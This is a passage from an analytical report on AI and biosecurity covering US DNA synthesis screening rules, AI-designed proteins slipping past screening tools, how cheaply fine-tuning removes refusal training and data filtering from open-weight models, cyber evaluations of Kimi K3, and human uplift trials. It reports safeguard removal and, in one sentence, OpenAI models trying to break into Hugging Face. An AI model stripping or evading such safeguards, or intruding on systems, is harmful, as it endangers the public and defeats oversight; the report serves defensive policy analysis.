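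NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026) sets out the main provisions. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks.) Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another organisation, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from an approved "Adherent Supplier". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. An approved supplier must:

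- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screening system that NIST has verified;
- check who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm behind it, and test screening systems and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that the health department will work with the agriculture department to publish the list of approved suppliers.

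The rules for benchtop machines are stricter than before. A new machine may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, and it may work offline only under conditions NIST has checked. This matters because a laboratory with its own machine has no supplier to check its orders.

Those who break the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, with full effect in October 2027.

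Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, relays the views of three of them from interviews in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make misuse harder, but finds some of the wording vague and is not satisfied with the minimum length for screening. He also notes that the policy covers only scientists with federal funding, and hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen everyone.

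Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the machines already in laboratories. The new rules apply to new machines, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. She adds that the policy applies only in the US and covers only one of the ways to obtain or alter DNA.

Endy's main worry is whether NIST will get the money to do a great deal of work in a short time. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Esvelt also expects a heavy workload for university biosafety officers. Whether the policy works depends partly on NIST's funding, because a certificate from an agency that cannot afford to test suppliers would be little better than the self-declarations it replaces.

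### Extending the rules

A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to join the scheme. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. This helps explain why several large US suppliers have asked Congress to regulate the whole market.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry runs. The signatures from DNA manufacturers are stronger evidence that the burden is tolerable, since those companies would have to do the screening.

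Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers and set up audits and adversarial tests of that screening. A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST develop technical standards.

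NTI wants Congress to merge Senate bill S. 3741 with House bill H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Its preferred version would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as ordinary suppliers, and would give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules. A law would last longer than the November policy, which any later administration can rewrite.

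Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would put screening duties into EU law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American effort with those in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers and might then find it easier to apply them to everyone. This is plausible for large exporters but much less so for small firms that sell only at home.

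Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, has set four targets for 2030 that make it possible to judge progress (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The first is for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. The second is for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The third is for legitimate customers to still get DNA cheaply and easily. The fourth is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a misuser cannot easily find out which suppliers might let an order through.

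The ambiguity matters because the other targets leave a sizeable gap. If 80% of companies screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous sequence, only about 72% of companies would stop a dangerous order. Someone who knew which companies were in the other 28% could order from one of them. Someone who didn't know would run a high risk of refusal with each attempt, and the supplier might also report the order to the police. Defenders of screening care so much about reporting because a person who is refused but not reported can try again.

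### Proteins that AI has designed

Suppliers' screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI tools can now design proteins that differ from any in nature. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a test of four screening tools on the sequences of AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, then worked with the tools' makers on a software update.

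Before the update, detection varied widely, and one tool flagged fewer than a quarter of the variants. Afterwards, the tools detected on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work, according to computer predictions. They detected a smaller share of the others, many of which would probably have been harmless. The researchers made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so the study doesn't show how many of the designs were dangerous.

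This outcome is somewhat encouraging for defenders of screening, because the makers of the screening tools fixed most of a serious weakness with an update before any known attack had exploited it. But the update addressed the design tools available at the time. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against lists varies across the industry and will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. It recommends a standard screening system that uses AI.

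Sentinel Bio's staff have become more cautious too. Monrad and colleagues write that because of technical advances over the previous six months, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that many current procedures may need further fixes to handle AI agents. They are funding work on shorter sequences and better algorithms. They remain optimistic, but say they would make screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable than they had hoped.

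Another approach is to help suppliers recognise designs they can trust. Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* (2026), puts a watermark into AI-designed proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the design tool chooses some of them according to a hidden pattern that leaves the protein's function intact. When a customer orders the DNA for that protein, the supplier uses a key to check that the watermark is there and matches what the customer has said about the design.

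The watermark is useful because suppliers increasingly receive designs that resemble nothing in their databases and that they cannot confirm are safe. A design marked by a tool with good safeguards is more likely to be harmless, so the supplier can spend its time on other orders. The supplier's check therefore relies partly on safeguards earlier in the pipeline, inside the design tool.

NTI acknowledges that a watermark does not by itself prevent deliberate misuse. A missing watermark is also weak evidence, because natural proteins have none and neither do designs from tools that never adopted the system. Someone intending misuse would have good reason to choose such a tool. SynthID Bio is still a proof of concept, and it will help suppliers only if the makers of many design tools adopt it and share the means of checking for it.

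### Harms that screening cannot reach

DNA screening does nothing about fraud, harassment or hacking, and in biology it affects only people who need to order synthetic DNA. How much that matters depends partly on whether attackers find materials or knowledge harder to obtain. Screening also cannot stop a trusted scientist who has a legitimate reason to order a dangerous sequence but secretly plans to misuse it, even if both the sequence check and the customer check worked correctly.

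Some of its supporters are therefore looking for other chokepoints. Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on companies that run experiments for other people, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens and of plasmids, the small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. They also want better ways to pass warning signs to the police. A purchase that looks innocent on its own may look suspicious next to a request made to another company. Combining these signs would make evasion harder than any single supplier could, but companies would have to share information about their customers.

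Progress has been slow even on the better-known problems. Monrad and colleagues have targets that depend on securing benchtop synthesisers, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that governments lack the monitoring and enforcement capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

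Gronvall, who supports screening, calls it one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures against pandemics, whether natural or man-made. A vaccine protects people just as well whether the pathogen came from a bat, a supplier that never screened or a machine bought in 2020. This spending will probably do some good even if no one ever attempts an attack, so it is easier to justify than a safeguard whose only purpose is to stop a rare event.

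Public health surveillance, which means watching for unusual outbreaks, lets people respond sooner. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) use COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring systems. Alongside prevention, they plan for detection, response, resilience and attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. As the title suggests, these measures can also deter attacks, because someone who expects an outbreak to be contained quickly and traced to its source has less reason to start one. That may influence a government or an organised group, but it is less likely to deter a person who does not care about being caught.

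These measures begin to work only after people have fallen ill. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived exceptionally fast, reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then more than a million people had died.

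## Whether safeguards survive when anyone can download the model

Safeguards in or around a model depend on who holds its weights, while vaccines and outbreak monitoring work the same way whichever AI model an attacker used. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce screening or account bans, or recall the model. If testers find a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

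Refusal training stays in the published weights, but a little fine-tuning can remove it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, although V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks.

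Data filtering survives better, because the weights contain no block to remove and someone would have to teach the model the missing subject. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that open release shifts risk reduction to pretraining and to the rest of society. It builds on an earlier framework that managed moderately risky models by checking users' identities, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. All of these measures require control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

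Open models are useful partly because of this same loss of control. UK AISI points out that an organisation can run one without sending data to a supplier, and no supplier can later alter or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Deep Ignorance showed that a filter could withstand much more fine-tuning than post-training safeguards, but it tested models of only one size. In October 2026, Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues reported results for a range of sizes in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Biologists use them to predict how proteins behave and design new ones.

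Developers usually release these models with open weights, and their preferred safeguard has been filtering the training data. Evo 2 relies on this, as does the open version of the protein model ESM3, which was trained without a large set of viral proteins. ESM3's developers showed that the filtering made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but they did not establish how hard it would be to restore that ability.

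Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the existing ESM-2 design. They compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the database. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8%.

The researchers tested the model in three ways. They hid amino acids in a protein and had the model guess them. They had it rank mutations by their effect and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. They also tested whether the model's internal activity could be used to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

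Filtering reduced all three skills on viral proteins, and the largest models lost the most. This table shows results for the three largest sizes. A ranking scores 1 if it matches the laboratory's exactly and 0 if it is unrelated.

| Parameters | Change in accuracy at predicting contacts, viral proteins | Change in mutation ranking score, viral proteins | Computing cost to restore guessing of hidden amino acids |
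|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | −1.6 points | No significant change | About $1 |
| 650 million | −1.7 points | −0.068 | About $15 |
| 3 billion | −2.8 points | −0.124 | $47–79 |

The costs are for models trained with the widest filter. The costs for the two smaller models are calculated from the paper's estimates of the computation needed, at its price of $4 per chip-hour.

The filtered models remained about as good with other proteins. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the mutation score on non-viral proteins by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. On viral proteins, the gains were 0.196 and 0.071, so filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford, and later Roland and colleagues, had found the same trend in language models.

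At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on guessing viral amino acids. The effect varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss of ability to guess amino acids. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation ranking got worse. The family that includes influenza showed almost no loss. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so filtering could remove more ability there.

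The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences it had left out. Within 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a specialised AI chip, the largest model could predict viral amino acids as well as its unfiltered counterpart. Recovering its ability to rank mutations took roughly a third as much computing time. The recovered and unfiltered models also performed almost equally well after further training on the same laboratory measurements. The recovered models were slightly worse with non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

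These results come from one family of models that was already fairly weak on viruses, and the team trained each model only once. The tests measure prediction, and nobody yet knows how to convert a lower score into a lower risk of harm. An earlier team had fine-tuned Evo 2 itself on viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. We don't know how much of the lost ability that team recovered, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison.

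### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that the computing needed to undo the filter in the Deep Ignorance models would cost less than $100. O'Brien's team had reported about 17 hours on two chips for its fine-tuning attacks. Maiwald's team takes this as the total for four runs, so one run would need close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170, which is still trivial for anyone with a serious purpose. The estimate also assumes that one run restores the lost ability, but O'Brien's team says its filtered models resisted those runs, so a full recovery may cost more.

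Before the protein study appeared, O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that the computing required would not stop a determined person, but they thought the need for good training data might. Their biology text and test questions both came from WMDP, a collection whose developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. From this, O'Brien's team inferred that collecting good material for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material might be considerably harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute.

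The $200,000 is a rough guide to what an attacker would pay, because it includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker does not need. O'Brien's team also acknowledges that nobody knows how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

For protein models, Maiwald's side has the stronger case. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, already sorted by virus and in the form the model learns from, so it is reasonable to leave out the cost of data, as the team argues. For language models, O'Brien's side has the stronger case, because practical laboratory knowledge is scattered, much of it is unwritten, and a novice cannot easily tell a sound method from a useless one. Someone with the expertise to collect and check such material also needs the model less.

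But a dataset or a restored model has to be made only once. If one skilled person publishes either, everyone else can copy it for free. A developer judging whether a filter will keep working should therefore consider the most capable person who might undo it and share the result, as well as the typical misuser.

Maiwald and colleagues consider it plausible that the cost of computing could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models. In their protein study, the cost rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued up to 3 trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open models, recovery would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000. This estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend from small protein models to models a thousand times larger, and the researchers think cheaper methods than theirs may exist.

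They conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models, or that someone must control access to the data. One result makes data controls look promising. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and did not make up the loss from what they had learned about others. Restricting data on a newly studied group of viruses could therefore keep a model from becoming capable with that group, but it would do little about sequences that are already public.

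### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

The strongest open models are now good enough at hacking that it matters in practice whether their safeguards survive release. In July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model could get towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

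In a second test, K3 attacked a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI judge that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

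K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers had to switch off their outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. A criminal would therefore find less difference between K3 and an American service than the scores suggest.

The Decoder suggests that those safeguards may help explain K3's low scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If Moonshot did, the answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it. This explanation is speculative and relies on an accusation, but if it is right, screening a closed model also limits what the makers of open models can copy from it.

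Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and tried to limit the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter summary of the company's announcement, the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in its "mid-training" data, used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

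The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of Linux. A task counted as solved if the model got its own code to run on the target within three attempts. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removals solved 90.5%. Constantin gives 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model.

K3.1 Pro therefore kept most of its improvement. It would have gained about 57 points over K3 without the removals, which took away 9.5, or about a sixth. The two releases were 14 weeks apart, and at that pace 9.5 points amounts to two to four weeks of progress, depending on how much harder it is to gain points near the top of the scale. A likely reason for the small effect is that writing an attack depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

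Moonshot set itself a limited goal. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights better at hacking than any existing model. Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the removals moved the model from just above DeepSeek's to just below it. That meets the goal, but people could already get a slightly better hacking model from another open developer.

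It also matters when Moonshot removed the data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3. Anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining was presumably still in the weights when the new training began. Moonshot is therefore a poorer example of filtering before training than the early news reports suggested, and we should not expect K3.1 Pro to resist fine-tuning as the Deep Ignorance models did.

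It is not known how easily someone could restore the missing skill. Moonshot promised the weights by November 4, and no outside test of recovery appears to have come out in the month since. Such a test would be valuable because Moonshot has already published the two scores needed for comparison. But recovery could restore at most 9.5 points, and the ability the model still has is probably the greater concern.

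### A delay of four to seven months

If a determined person can undo every safeguard in an open model, developers and governments can still try to gain time. The most capable models have so far been closed, and open models reach the same level some months later. During those months, the developer of the closed model can screen its users and give defenders better access than everyone else.

UK AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performed most like each open model. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where the model has to plan and carry out a long attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. *Cyber risks sharpen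 as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in June a senior official at the institute had put the delay at five to seven months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. So when an ability reaches open models, more people can afford to use it at scale.

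How far a model trails in ability when it is a few months behind depends on how fast models are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length here means the time a human expert would need. At this rate, a model four to seven months behind would manage tasks between about a third and a half as long. Faster progress would widen the gap in ability, but defenders would still have only the same few months to prepare for each new level.

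Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded. If the earlier pattern held, an open model of similar ability would have arrived between August and November 2026. The institute warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match these two on the same schedule. K3's July results leave room for doubt, since it was still far behind the best American models.

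Most of this delay exists because open developers need time to catch up. In the meantime, safeguards on closed models keep the new ability from people who would misuse it. Filtering an open model's training data can lengthen the delay slightly. For Moonshot, the extra delay was a matter of weeks, and another developer can eliminate it by releasing an unfiltered model.

### Whether defenders can use the time

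Anthropic tried to use the delay. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their software. The plan depends on those organisations repairing the flaws before an open model can find them, because attackers could then exploit any flaw that had been reported but not fixed.

Finding flaws faster does not guarantee faster repair. A better model does not give volunteer maintainers more time to check reports and test fixes, so reported flaws can accumulate while the software stays vulnerable. The number of fixes is also an incomplete measure, because a few hundred repairs to widely used software could prevent more harm than thousands elsewhere.

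After the maintainer publishes a fix, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes this point about essential services, which benefit from AI's discovery of flaws only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes. The committee also lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. Parliament alone can do little about this gap because most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China.

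Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The AI platform Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to break into it in July, according to The Decoder. The end of the delay helps both sides, but an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may take months to install an update.

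UK AISI cautions that its estimate covers only hacking. If open models were equally close behind in biology, governments would also struggle to act there before those models caught up. The American policy on DNA screening, for example, allows 340 days for its introduction.

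## Whether knowledge is the main barrier to biological harm

The months before open models catch up protect people from biological attacks only if attackers need a model's help. Some researchers think they do, because most people who might want to start an epidemic don't know how. On this view, a model that explains the science removes the main obstacle, so safeguards in or around the model matter most. Others reply that the science has been in libraries for decades, and that lack of laboratory experience and difficulty getting materials stop people. They would put more effort into prevention at laboratories and suppliers.

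An attacker has to get past all these obstacles, so the argument over which is the main one can mislead. A more useful measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with ordinary resources. Uplift limits what a safeguard on the model can achieve, because a person who loses the model can still use the internet. If *U* is the success rate with a model divided by the success rate without one, then

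Largest share of successes that a model safeguard can prevent = 1 − 1/*U*

Even a perfect safeguard prevents no successes when *U* is 1, but it could prevent 80% of them when *U* is 5. The formula leaves out people who would never have tried without a model, so it somewhat underestimates the safeguard's benefit. DNA screening isn't limited by *U*, because it also stops people who never used AI.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

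By early 2025, written tests suggested that uplift might be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But written tests do not measure whether a beginner can do laboratory work with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on that question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of relevant experience. The team randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

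Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and made them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). That gives a *U* of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, but also with models more than doubling it.

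The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

People with models made somewhat more partial progress than those without. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Those with models also finished the task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 stages, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group reached the stage.

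Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By the formula above, a perfect safeguard on mid-2025 models would have prevented about 30% of successes on such a task at the central estimate, and 62% at the top of the interval.

These results support spending on the later stages, but only for models of that age. They also don't show how hard materials are to get, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. The researchers add that participants did the tasks separately and that some tasks were easier than the real work. The results therefore don't show that the few who finished could have carried out a whole project alone.

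### Poor technique or bad advice

Several findings suggest that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey laboratory technique better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better than light users on the task that most people managed.

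Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with choosing suitable materials and a method, a problem people could solve at a computer before any bench work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the model group had made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, which gives a rate of 21% and made technique look like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

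The models had often given these people wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that someone who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench even with the right ones. The 29 may also have been the more careful workers, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the rest. Still, a lack of correct information caused some of the failures that looked like poor manual skill.

A newer model can supply that information. The team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly written questions better. If so, the 2025 result will understate what current models can do, and safeguards on those models would prevent more than the 30% calculated above. The size of the difference is unknown, because better advice on one part of a task is not a measure of how many more people would finish it.

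### The same generation of models at a desk

Models of the same generation already made a large difference on written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with models and with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or with the internet alone.

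After adjustment for differences between people and questions, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts, who worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

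o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were available in both studies, so the age of the models cannot explain why one found a large effect and the other found little. The difference is probably due to the kind of work. A novice can finish a written problem by copying a correct answer from a model, but lab work must be carried out by hand, and one mistake can undo several pieces of good advice. The novice also has to notice when something has gone wrong and repeat the work, sometimes for days.

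Models provided no uplift on one of the desk tasks. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the main published paper on the subject, and those without models scored 58.2%, compared with 53.4% for those with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspect that having the paper meant participants mostly had to read rather than search for information. This fits the argument by O'Brien and colleagues that a model adds little when the information is easy to find. The support is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants and the models refused some requests.

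In the desk study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past the safeguards. These were mid-2025 models, and Anthropic's 2026 biology classifiers were much stricter. The study shows that a model can supply a good deal of knowledge worth protecting, and that the safeguards of the time barely restricted it.

Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so uplift may rise even without new models if people learn to use the current ones better.

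### What developers test

RAND published one of the first exercises of this kind in 2024. Teams planned a hypothetical attack on paper, some with a language model and some without, and the two groups' plans were about equally workable. The models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

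Anthropic ran a harder version for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Each had 16 hours, spread over several days. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
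|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group that had only the internet, but the control group had just six people. The other differences are hard to interpret. Users of Opus 4.6 made more errors than users of the older Opus model, perhaps because they had one day less or because ten people is too few to average out luck.

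Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and the best one had two critical errors. In this trial, lack of knowledge was still an obstacle for trained biologists using one of the strongest models of the day. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at an average below 1.8 errors, and it stresses that experts would find even a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

In September 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a defensive problem. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a plant disease specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

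Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the exercise without the model. None of them had to try, and the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so their answers don't provide a value for *U*. They do suggest that a model can give a trained scientist much of the knowledge a specialist would otherwise supply.

Anthropic also asked experts to plan harmful scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, which Anthropic reserves for rare insights of the kind a world-leading specialist could offer. Science fellows at the company, who were not specialists in the subject, tried a similar exercise and produced plans with significant gaps. The model made errors of scale and presented guesses as firm figures. People who knew enough to challenge it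 usually caught these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

Anthropic has become less sure how much its models could help someone cause biological harm. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. It says it cannot be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with only basic technical training, and it applies protections as if the model could. In an outside review, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to enlarge its human trials and have independent parties assess the risk.

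Developers' trials, unlike academic ones, test models that are close to the newest. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, but by November Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2. To move faster, developers test fewer people. If one person in a hundred could use a model to do something otherwise far beyond them, a group of 12 would have an 89% chance of including no such person, and even the 77 people in the laboratory trial would have a 46% chance. A small trial can therefore produce a reassuring average because it happened to include none of these people.

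### Skills that nobody writes down

People who doubt that AI adds much danger often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how gained through experience that is hard to put into words. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past weapons programmes depended on experienced people working together over years, and that written instructions were a poor substitute when those people left or the work moved elsewhere. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

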